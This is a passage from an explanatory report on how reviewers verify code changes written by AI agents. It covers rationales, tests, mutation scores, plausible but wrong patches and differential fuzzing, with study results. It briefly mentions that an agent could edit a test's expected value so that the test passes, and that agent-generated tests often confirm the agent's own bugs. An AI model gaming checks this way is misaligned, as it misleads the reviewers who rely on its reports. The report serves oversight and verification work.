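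The most common reason for a miss was that the model defended its mistake consistently. This limits any method that relies on contradictions. An agent that assumes `lo` and `hi` are list positions can answer every question about the midpoint change without contradicting itself.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Kang and colleagues tested AutoSD's explanations on 14 students and six professional developers. They used 12 patches, six for bugs they had created and six for bugs from real Python projects. Every patch made the failing test pass, but four were incorrect. Each participant judged six patches and saw explanations for three of them, chosen at random.

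With explanations, participants were more accurate on seven patches, including five of the six for real bugs, and less accurate on two. They took about the same time either way. Accuracy improved on both incorrect patches for real bugs, so the explanations did not simply make people more willing to accept patches. But only about five people judged each patch in each condition, so a single answer could change a patch's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

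The two declines had different causes. On one patch, the explanation made participants more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. On the other, those who answered wrongly had accepted the model's faulty reasoning without much scrutiny. Participants' opinions of an explanation did not reliably indicate whether it helped them. Only 16% liked the explanation of one incorrect patch, yet participants judged that patch more accurately with the explanation than without it.

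More recent agents produce much longer records of their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carried out tasks in a web browser and logged its steps with text and screenshots. The tasks did not involve reviewing code, but participants faced the similar problem of deciding whether a result was right from the agent's account of how it got there.

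In the first study, participants worked with the agent's usual log. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited summary that linked statements to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

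| Summary | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and the flowchart showed the plan more clearly than the misreading.

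For the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new interface. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the usual log. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

Participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. Their figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from two fewer false rejections. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

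The tick marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own log, so any requirement the agent had wrongly logged as met got a green tick. The interface made the agent's claims easier to look up, but also made them seem as if someone had already checked them.

In both of these experiments, errors in the explanation may have misled people. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) avoided this problem by correcting the explanations where necessary to match the code. A language model wrote programs that analysed a company's marketing data, then described the methods and results in prose. Ten marketing and sales professionals, none of them programmers, read the corrected descriptions of eight analyses and listed the flaws they found. Each description carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants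 were paid $8, and the three best earned a $6 bonus.

Every analysis had at least one flaw. Participants did not consistently detect any of these flaws, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. They were better at noticing explicit mistakes than omissions. When the model chose variables for predicting sales, nobody named the important ones it left out. Most also did not point out that an explanation of sudden sales peaks omitted holidays, which a marketing professional would surely know about.

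Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 other people. They split the prose into separate steps, and in half of the cases they also listed two alternatives to each step. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants had noticed this. Eight of nine noticed with separate steps alone, but only four of nine did when alternatives were added. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not flaws that the alternatives pointed to. The groups are too small to say which format is better. The participants also could not see the code, so programmers who can see it might do better. Every analysis had a flaw, so the study could not measure how often people reject correct ones.

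### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of when explanations help people decide whether to accept an AI's answer. It sets a high standard, which is that the person and the AI together should do better than either would alone. In this theory, an explanation can achieve this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

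Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, they must either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. The person can then accept the good answers and solve only the mazes where the AI failed. This can work even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

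Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the explanations in those 24 comparisons showed which features of the input had influenced the AI. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known.

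On this theory, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully records how the AI reached its answer. A path through the maze is good evidence even if the AI found it by luck. Similarly, the argument about even numbers and rounding supports the midpoint change for non-negative values, whether or not the agent thought of it before writing the line.

The maze example also shows why some claims are hard to support. A valid path proves that a way through exists, but proving that there is none takes more than one failed path. Similarly, a path to one of three exits is little help in deciding which exit is closest, because the person also needs to know about the other two. Many claims about code changes are like this, including "same result", which covers every possible input.

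The experiments support part of the theory. Virk and Liu gave participants accurate accounts of what the program had done but little help in checking whether it was the right thing to do, and the participants performed badly. In the Magentic-UI studies, people did worst with the flowchart, which mainly showed the process. AutoSD's explanations included values from a real debugger and seem to have helped, although Kang and colleagues did not test whether participants used those values to verify the patches.

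The third Magentic-UI study fits the theory less well. The new interface put the evidence for each requirement one click away, which should have made checking easier. People found errors faster but caught no more of them. Fok and Weld could answer that the interface did not make checking easy enough, since their theory treats verifiability as a matter of degree. But that answer becomes circular if researchers decide how verifiable an explanation was only after seeing whether it helped. A more natural reading is that verifiability is necessary but not sufficient. People also have to carry out the check, and the evidence has to include the place where the agent went wrong. Participants often confirmed the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error somewhere else.

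### Other reasons to write a rationale

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual answers, and acknowledge that explanations have other uses, such as debugging, auditing or learning from an AI system. A rationale for a code change can likewise be useful even if it doesn't prove that the change is correct.

A written rationale can direct reviewers' attention. Several students in the AutoSD study read the explanation first to find out which part of the code to examine. This guidance is useful because even the order of files in a diff can affect which bugs reviewers find, but the agent may direct them to the wrong place. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies complained that citations force people "to go on the same path" as the agent, so that they never consult other sources.

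A rationale can also record intent, which reviewers cannot always recover from the code. The midpoint diff does not show whether its purpose was to prevent overflow, change the rounding or tidy up the code. A reviewer who knows that the purpose was to prevent overflow can ask whether the values ever get large enough to cause it. Only one of the six professional developers in the AutoSD study was satisfied with the explanations, and several said that explanations should connect the patch to a specification or to the business rules that the program implements. Without that connection, they said, a developer had to verify the explanation rigorously and still gained little from it.

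Assumptions may be the most useful thing a rationale can expose. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In the aquarium task, the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. The family can quickly correct that assumption if it is written down. But an agent can list only what it recognises as an assumption. Two participants in the third study reasonably worried that a short or empty list meant that something was missing.

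### What makes a rationale checkable

A reviewer can check a rationale when each claim in it refers to a line of the program, a test they can run or a stated assumption. The reference has to be relevant, however, because an agent can just as easily add line numbers to a wrong argument. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had three language models explain 12 bugs from different combinations of evidence, then try to fix the bugs using those explanations. The researchers scored each explanation on six criteria, including whether it referred to at least two specific lines or functions. That criterion predicted a successful fix less well than whether the explanation identified the right problem, traced how it caused the failure and gave usable next steps.

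The quality of the explanation seemed to greatly affect whether a fix worked. When one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, received three kinds of evidence, 89% of its fixes passed the previously failing test with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, compared with 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter. With no explanation, 50% passed. Some of the gap between the quarters may arise because some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix. For two of the three models, the source code and the failing test improved the explanations most, while adding the code's written documentation often made them worse.

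For the midpoint change, the agent could replace "same result, avoids overflow" with four claims:

| Claim | What the reviewer examines | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Only the midpoint calculation changes. | The diff | Any other changed line |
| The new line gives the right midpoint when the old sum would overflow. | A test with 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, run on the team's server | Any result other than 1,750,000,000 |
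| Otherwise, both lines give the same result whenever 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`. | The argument about even numbers and rounding | A pair in that range with different results |
| This program always satisfies 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`, because both values are list positions. | The lines that set `lo` and `hi` | A line that can make `lo` negative or greater than `hi` |

The agent could also write the last condition into the program as an assertion, which the computer checks each time the code runs. This version is longer than the original, and an agent could still get any of the four claims wrong. But a reviewer no longer has to think of negative numbers unprompted. If the program works with map coordinates, they can find the mistake by looking up where `lo` gets its value.

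## Tests as evidence for a change

Anyone can reproduce a test's result by running it, whereas a rationale has to convince its reader. This makes tests useful when the author is an agent whose claims are weak evidence. However, passing tests cover less than reviewers often assume, and an agent can write wrong code that passes all of them.

### What a passing test establishes

A test combines an input with an oracle, which is the means of deciding whether the output is right. The oracle is often a single expected value that the test's author wrote down. A pass shows only that the output for that input satisfied the oracle, so a weak oracle makes the pass weak evidence. For example, if the oracle for a midpoint function checks only that the program didn't crash, the test will pass whatever midpoint the function returns.

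Suppose the agent's pull request for the midpoint change includes three tests:

| `lo`, `hi` | Expected | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The tests sensibly cover an ordinary range, one whose midpoint needs rounding, and one with a single entry. But all three would also pass if the agent had changed nothing, because they don't cover the overflow that the change fixes or the negative numbers for which it gives different results.

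A test with −3 and 0 would reveal that difference, but it needs an oracle, meaning a way to determine the correct result. The exact midpoint is −1.5, but the old line gives −1 and the new one gives −2. Which is right depends on how the program should round, so someone has to decide that or establish that negative values never occur. If the agent gets the expected value by running its own code, it will write −2 and the test will pass, whether or not −2 is correct.

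### A test that fails before the change and passes after it

A test is much stronger evidence for a repair if it fails on the old code. For the midpoint change, the procedure has four steps:

1. The author states the expected output and where it comes from. For 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 it is 1,750,000,000, which a reviewer can confirm by hand without reading either line.
2. The team's server runs the test on the old code. On most machines the old line gives −397,483,648, so the test fails.
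3. The server runs the same test on the new code and it passes.
4. The server runs all the other tests, in case the change broke something else.

The failure in step 2 shows that the test can detect the problem. Without that failure, the test might pass for reasons unrelated to the change. The test must also stay the same between steps 2 and 3, or the agent could make it pass by editing the expected value. In C, signed overflow is undefined, so a compiler could happen to produce the right answer from the old line. Some compilers can add checks that stop the program when an overflow occurs, which makes the failure more dependable.

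These results support the claim "avoids overflow" for one pair of numbers. They don't support the claim "same result", which needs tests that pass on both the old and new code. A test that expects −1 for the pair −3 and 0 passes on the old line but fails on the new one, so it refutes the "same result" claim.

### Coverage and mutation score

Reviewers rarely have time to study every test, so many teams summarise a set of tests with a number. The most common is coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't detect a mistake in a line it never runs. High coverage is less informative. The three midpoint tests run the only line that changed, so their coverage of the change is 100%.

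Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate alteration, and runs the tests on every copy. These altered copies are mutants, and the tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input. No test could detect them, so the score leaves them out:

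mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here are six mutants of the new midpoint line:

| Mutant | Effect on the three tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `lo - (hi - lo) / 2` | −5 instead of 5 for 0, 10 | Detected |
| `lo + (hi - lo) * 2` | 20 instead of 5 for 0, 10 | Detected |
| `lo + (hi + lo) / 2` | 4 instead of 2 for 2, 3 | Detected |
| `lo + (hi - lo + 1) / 2` | 3 instead of 2 for 2, 3 | Detected |
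| `(lo + hi) / 2` | None | Missed |
| `(hi - lo) / 2 + lo` | None | Equivalent |

The tests detect four of the five mutants that differ from the original, a score of 80%. They miss the mutant that is the same as the old line. The test with two large numbers would detect it and raise the score to 100%, even though no test would yet contain a negative number. A perfect score means only that the tests detect the mutants somebody thought to generate. No general method can decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original, so a person or a model has to judge the doubtful ones.

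Tests written by agents can miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents natural-language specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked them to write tests. It then ran the tests on mutants, which are copies of the applications altered to violate one requirement each. The strongest agent's tests were mostly valid but detected just over half of the mutants. Giving agents a working copy of the application did not help. The agents' test suites were often too small and lacked the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the violations.

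### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Long before language models could write code, researchers found that a patch could pass its tests and still be wrong. GenProg, an early program-repair system, made random edits to a faulty program and kept those that passed the program's tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only two of the defects.

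Some of the failures came from weak oracles. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, which usually signals success, and not its output. Other patches were plausible but still wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program, and some plausible patches introduced security vulnerabilities. If the only test that touches a feature is the failing one, deleting the feature can make the whole suite pass. Qi and colleagues built a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, more of each than GenProg found.

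Modern agents write much better patches, but tests still let many wrong ones through. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. It grades an agent's patch with the project's existing tests and those that its developers added with their own fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They then strengthened the tests in stages:

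1. A language model wrote additional tests from the issue and the developers' fix.
2. A coverage tool found relevant lines that no test executed, and the model wrote tests for them.
3. The model wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the original tests, then wrote new tests to reject any that still got through.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first stage exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised that number only to 198, while adding tests against wrong patches raised it to 251. Most of the errors the tests had missed were in code they already ran.

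In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches that omitted the conversion still passed. They would fail on a password stored as a number.

The exact rejection rate is uncertain, because tests can also be too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests and found 53 tasks in which a test required an incidental detail of the developers' fix. They revised those tests. Without these tasks, the count would have been 1,683 rejections. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with an overly strict test, not the share of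 correct patches that the tests rejected. Still, the researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and assigned an error to each. The most common errors were faulty logic (47) and fixes that handled the main case but not the edge cases (35).

The benchmark's original tests have the same fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks on which models had performed inconsistently. Experienced engineers found that some tests required one particular implementation and others checked requirements missing from the issue, so an agent could solve such a task correctly and still fail.

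The stronger tests are also incomplete. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) began with 30 Django patches that had passed both the original and the strengthened tests. Three turned out to be wrong, each failing on an input that the official fix handles but no test uses.

Tests therefore need the same two measures as reviewers, a catch rate and a false rejection rate. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies both, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. But it labels a patch correct if it passes the task's official tests, so if a new test rejects a wrong patch that the official tests missed, that would be counted as a false rejection.

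### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

When an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five language models. They collected faulty solutions to programming tasks, leaving out those that failed more than half of the reference tests because those faults were too easy to find. Each model then wrote tests both in the same conversation as the faulty code and in a new conversation where it saw only the task description. The tests counted as detecting the fault if one of them failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

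Tests written by models detected about 14% of the faults when the models had already written the code and 25% when they saw only the description. Neither the number of tests nor coverage, which was mostly above 95% in both cases, explained the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question their own tests did not close it. When Konstantinou and colleagues showed a model both the code and the description, it did barely better than with the code alone. It apparently based its expected outputs on what the code did rather than what the task required.

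*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a buggy Java program that compared a piece of text with an object of a different type, which always comes out false. A model that saw this code wrote a test that required that result, as if it were intended. The same study found that coverage is a moderately good guide to bug detection when a model writes tests from correct code, but a poor one when the code contains the bug. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

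Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now out of date, so current agents may detect more. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues also suggests an easy way to improve the tests, which is to have a separate session write them from the task description. For example, a session that has seen only a request for the midpoint of two map coordinates has a reason to try negative numbers. But tests written in a new conversation still missed three quarters of the faults, which may be because the same model can misread the same description twice.

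### How people respond to passing checks

A reviewer could compensate for weak tests by continuing to check the code after it passes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Thirty-six participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. Each task had written requirements and hidden checks that the code had to pass before the participant could hand it off. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

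The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a silent defect that passed the checks in two, and had a defect that made the checks fail in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. One task was to total each gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions might not expose this silent defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

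Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 9 of 12 for the refund defect to 1 of 12 for a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time was a better indicator of whether they had caught it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent on the repair, so it overstates the difference in time spent checking.

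Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they give no catch rate. The design made identifying them almost inevitable, since a comment alongside the failed checks described the problem and participants could not hand off the code until the checks passed. The study therefore can't show how much better people are at catching visible defects. It also gives no false rejection rate for the correct code.

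It does show in detail where people's checking broke down:

| Stage reached in the silent-defect tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this route. Few trusted the checks alone, but many of their extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In five tasks, participants had output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. One participant said that when the tests and checks both passed, they "assumed the solution was correct."

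After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had been wrong. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this result is only suggestive.

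### The harm from plausible but wrong patches

A wrong patch that passes the tests can also leave a programmer worse off than no patch. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, asked 40 student developers to repair real defects in Java projects. They chose nine defects for which repair tools had produced both a correct patch and a deceptive one, which passed all the project's tests without properly fixing the defect. Each participant had about 30 minutes for each of four tasks. They received no patch in one task, and in the others they received a developer's patch, a correct patch from a tool or a deceptive one, without being told which. The researchers warned them that a patch could pass all the tests without fixing the bug.

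| Suggestion | Correct | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed a test | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive patch from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer's patch | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Deceptive patches increased the number of wrong repairs that passed the tests from 6 to 27. The fall in correct repairs, from 15 to 8, is less certain (p between 0.06 and 0.08). Many participants who had no suggested patch submitted nothing, which is safer than submitting a bug that looks like a repair. Participants rated the deceptive patches lower in quality than the correct ones, yet two thirds still submitted a wrong repair. Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers were less likely to be misled.

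Whether suggestions help overall depends on how many are deceptive. At the rates in the table, if half of a tool's suggestions were correct, 59% of repairs would be correct, up from 38% without suggestions, but the share that were wrong and still passed the tests would rise from 15% to 34%. If four fifths of suggestions were correct, 82% of repairs would be correct, and about 14% would be wrong and still pass the tests, close to the 15% without suggestions. These estimates are rough because they apply results from students and small defects to other settings.

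An earlier experiment by Tao, Kim and colleagues, *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), pointed the same way. They recruited 95 students, engineers and online workers to fix five real bugs. Some tasks came with only the name of the faulty method, and others with a generated patch of high or low quality. Participants' repairs were correct 48% of the time with the name alone, 71% with a high-quality patch and 33% with a low-quality one. All the generated patches had passed the tests. The quality labels came from rankings by other programmers, who also considered how understandable each patch was, so the labels are less clear-cut than those of Eladawy and colleagues.

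### Reading the tests before the code

Reviewers can read tests as well as run them. A test shows what its author thought the code should do, which might make the code easier to judge. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) examines this idea through the experiment that Bacchelli describes, in which some reviewers saw the tests first. Ninety-three developers took part, and the analysis covers 92 of them. They reviewed changes to a small arcade game, in which the researchers had planted bugs, some of them in the tests, and maintainability problems such as misleading names.

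| What reviewers saw | Bugs found in the main code | Bugs found in the tests | Maintainability problems found in the main code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first, then the main code | 28% | 40% | 8% |
| Main code first, then the tests | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Main code only | 28% | – | 18% |

The differences in the last two columns were statistically significant, but neither the order nor seeing the tests at all detectably affected how many bugs reviewers found in the main code. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have given more of it to whatever they saw first.

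Reading tests first may be more worthwhile when an agent wrote them, because a wrong expected value can hide a bug. Yet only 18% of the 103 developers surveyed by Spadini and colleagues always or almost always started with the tests, and many considered tests less important than the main code. Running tests automatically may also discourage reviewers from scrutinizing them. According to FORRT's *When testing meets code review*, an entry in a database of replication studies, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that GitHub reviewers discussed defects in test code even less after projects adopted GitHub Actions, which runs checks automatically.

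### Asking people what the code should do

If the hard part of a test is the expected output, a tool can generate the test and ask a person about that output. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that works this way:

1. The user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
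2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the result is undefined because the input should never occur.
5. TiCoder removes the candidates that conflict with a pass or fail answer. It then asks about another test or displays the remaining programs.

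TiCoder scores each test by splitting the candidates into those that pass and those that fail, then dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. It prefers the test with the higher score. Suppose the candidates are the two midpoint lines. Both pass a test that expects 2 for the pair 2 and 3, so that test scores 0 / 2 = 0. Only one passes a test that expects −1 for −3 and 0, so that test scores 1 / 1 = 1. TiCoder would therefore ask the user about the second test. A user who knows that the values are list positions could answer "undefined", supplying the missing precondition.

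In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks. Each task had five programs, four buggy ones written by a model and one correct one. When participants were given all five, they identified the correct one 40% of the time. With TiCoder, they first judged two tests and then chose from the programs that remained. They succeeded 84% of the time when they only had to approve or reject the tests, and 64% of the time when they had to supply the expected outputs themselves. The 64% rate was not significantly better than 40%. Both versions reduced participants' reported mental effort, and neither took significantly longer.

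The gap between 84% and 64% is partly because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. Half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have approved a test that wrongly expected 3. But in another task, both tests had wrong expected outputs and everyone rejected them. In this system, one wrong answer removes every correct program. The study was small, and the researchers picked tasks for which the model could write useful tests.

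Meta asks a similar question when reviewing changes to existing code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and protect against future mistakes, from catching tests, which are meant to fail on a faulty change before it is merged. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes catching tests for changes that look risky. A language model infers the purpose of the change and lists ways an attempt at it could go wrong. For each risk, it creates a mutant, a version of the old code with that fault introduced, and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the actual change and keeps those that fail.

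For the midpoint change, one such test would expect −1 for −3 and 0, and the new code would fail it. The failure alone doesn't prove that the change is wrong, because most changes are supposed to alter something. The expected value comes from the old code, which may be what needed fixing. The change's stated purpose helps to interpret the failure. Meta's system treats any difference in behaviour as suspicious if the author claims only to have reorganised the code, and "same result" is such a claim.

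Engineers first see a short question, not the test. In this case, it might be "The midpoint of −3 and 0 used to be −1 and is now −2. Is that expected?" Someone who knows that the values are map coordinates can answer immediately.

This method found more candidate bugs than ordinary test generation. Of the tests based on the purpose and risks of a change, 6.4% passed on the old code and failed on the new, compared with 0.8% of hardening tests that another mutation-based system wrote without seeing the change. Most of these failures were false alarms, so language models and fixed rules ranked them, and engineers on the project chose which to report. In about six weeks, Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers, eight of whom confirmed a real bug. Four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss each of the other 33 reports. The share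 of bugs the tests caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed in the same changes.

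## Showing how the program's behaviour changed

Meta's system runs both the old and new versions of the code, so it can prompt an engineer to say whether a changed result was intended. A behaviour comparison does this on a larger scale, running both versions on the same inputs and showing the reviewer where they differ. The old version acts as the oracle, so nobody has to work out expected outputs in advance, and a computer can try thousands of inputs. This suits refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. For other changes, someone has to decide which differences were intended.

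### From inputs to a short list of differences

Programmers call this method differential testing, or differential fuzzing when a program generates large numbers of inputs automatically. For the midpoint change, it has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs. A generator draws pairs of `lo` and `hi` from some range, such as −3 and 0.
2. Run both versions. Each runs in its own copy of the program, so that neither affects the other.
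3. Align the recorded values. If the tool records only final results, it pairs −1 with −2. If it also records values along the way, it has to match each one with its counterpart, even where lines have moved.
4. Show only the differences. The pair 2 and 8 gives 5 in both versions, so the reviewer never sees it.
5. Ask the reviewer which differences were intended. The agent's claim of "same result" implies that none were.

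If the tool finds no differences, the value of that result depends on which inputs it tried.

### Who chooses the inputs

Suppose the generator draws uniformly from all pairs of whole numbers with −100 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` ≤ 100. There are 201 × 202 / 2 = 20,301 such pairs. The two lines differ exactly when `lo + hi` is odd and negative, because the old line then rounds up and the new one rounds down. An odd sum needs one of the range's 101 even numbers and one of its 100 odd numbers, so 10,100 pairs have an odd sum. By symmetry, half of those sums are negative. The chance that one draw exposes the difference is 5,050 / 20,301, or about 24.9%. The chance that 20 independent draws all miss it is (1 − 0.249)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%.

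If the generator draws only non-negative numbers, no sum is negative and the difference never appears, however many draws it makes. A report of 20 million matching runs would look far more impressive than a report of 20, but it would still contain no evidence about negative numbers.

Reviewers should therefore look at the range of inputs before the number of runs. As with tests, an agent that assumes the inputs are list positions will probably try only list positions. If the program guarantees 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`, the narrow range is right, and negative inputs would only produce false alarms. Either way, the choice of inputs amounts to a precondition, which someone other than the agent should check.

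Language models can also choose test inputs poorly for a change they can see. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that model-written tests varied more with how much of the code's text had changed than with how much its behaviour had. The tests often missed small edits with large effects, which could include the midpoint change. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that directs the model to the changed code by telling it how to reach the changed functions and supplying existing tests with the lines they cover. The tool found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of the pull requests it examined, though these differences are not necessarily bugs, since most pull requests are supposed to change something.

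### How often AI refactorings change behaviour

When a model is asked only to reorganise code, any change in the program's behaviour is an error. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to simplify or speed up 364 small Python functions and programs, and to return the original code if they could not change it safely. The researchers then ran each version on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted behaviour as changed if even one output differed.

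| Source of the code | Refactorings analysed | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (functions) | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
| MBPP (functions) | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS (whole programs) | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |
| Total | 3,538 | 933 | 202 |

The share that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests missed about 22% of the ones that changed behaviour. APPS came with an average of 21 tests per problem and MBPP with three, yet both sets missed about the same share. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code.

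A reviewer who sees only that the tests passed needs to know what share of passing refactorings changed behaviour. If every refactoring that preserved behaviour passed its tests, about 2,800 passed in total, and the 202 that changed behaviour are roughly 7% of them. The true share could be higher, because the fuzzing may have missed some differences too.

These results leave out 830 refactorings that failed to compile or ran out of time, so they do not describe everything the models produced, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns. The models are also old, but *RefactorAssist* (2026) found that changes in behaviour were still common in all the models it tested, with a median of about 74% of refactorings passing their unit tests at the first attempt. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) are more positive, reporting in *CodeTaste* that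 coding agents do well on large refactorings specified in detail. But they judged whether the code still worked by running each project's own tests, which can miss changes like the 202 above.

The fuzzing study also needed rules for which inputs each function was meant to handle. A model had proposed these rules, such as the types of the inputs and how they relate to one another, and people had checked them. Without a rule such as `lo` ≤ `hi`, a fuzzer would report differences on invalid inputs.

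### Sorting intended differences from mistakes

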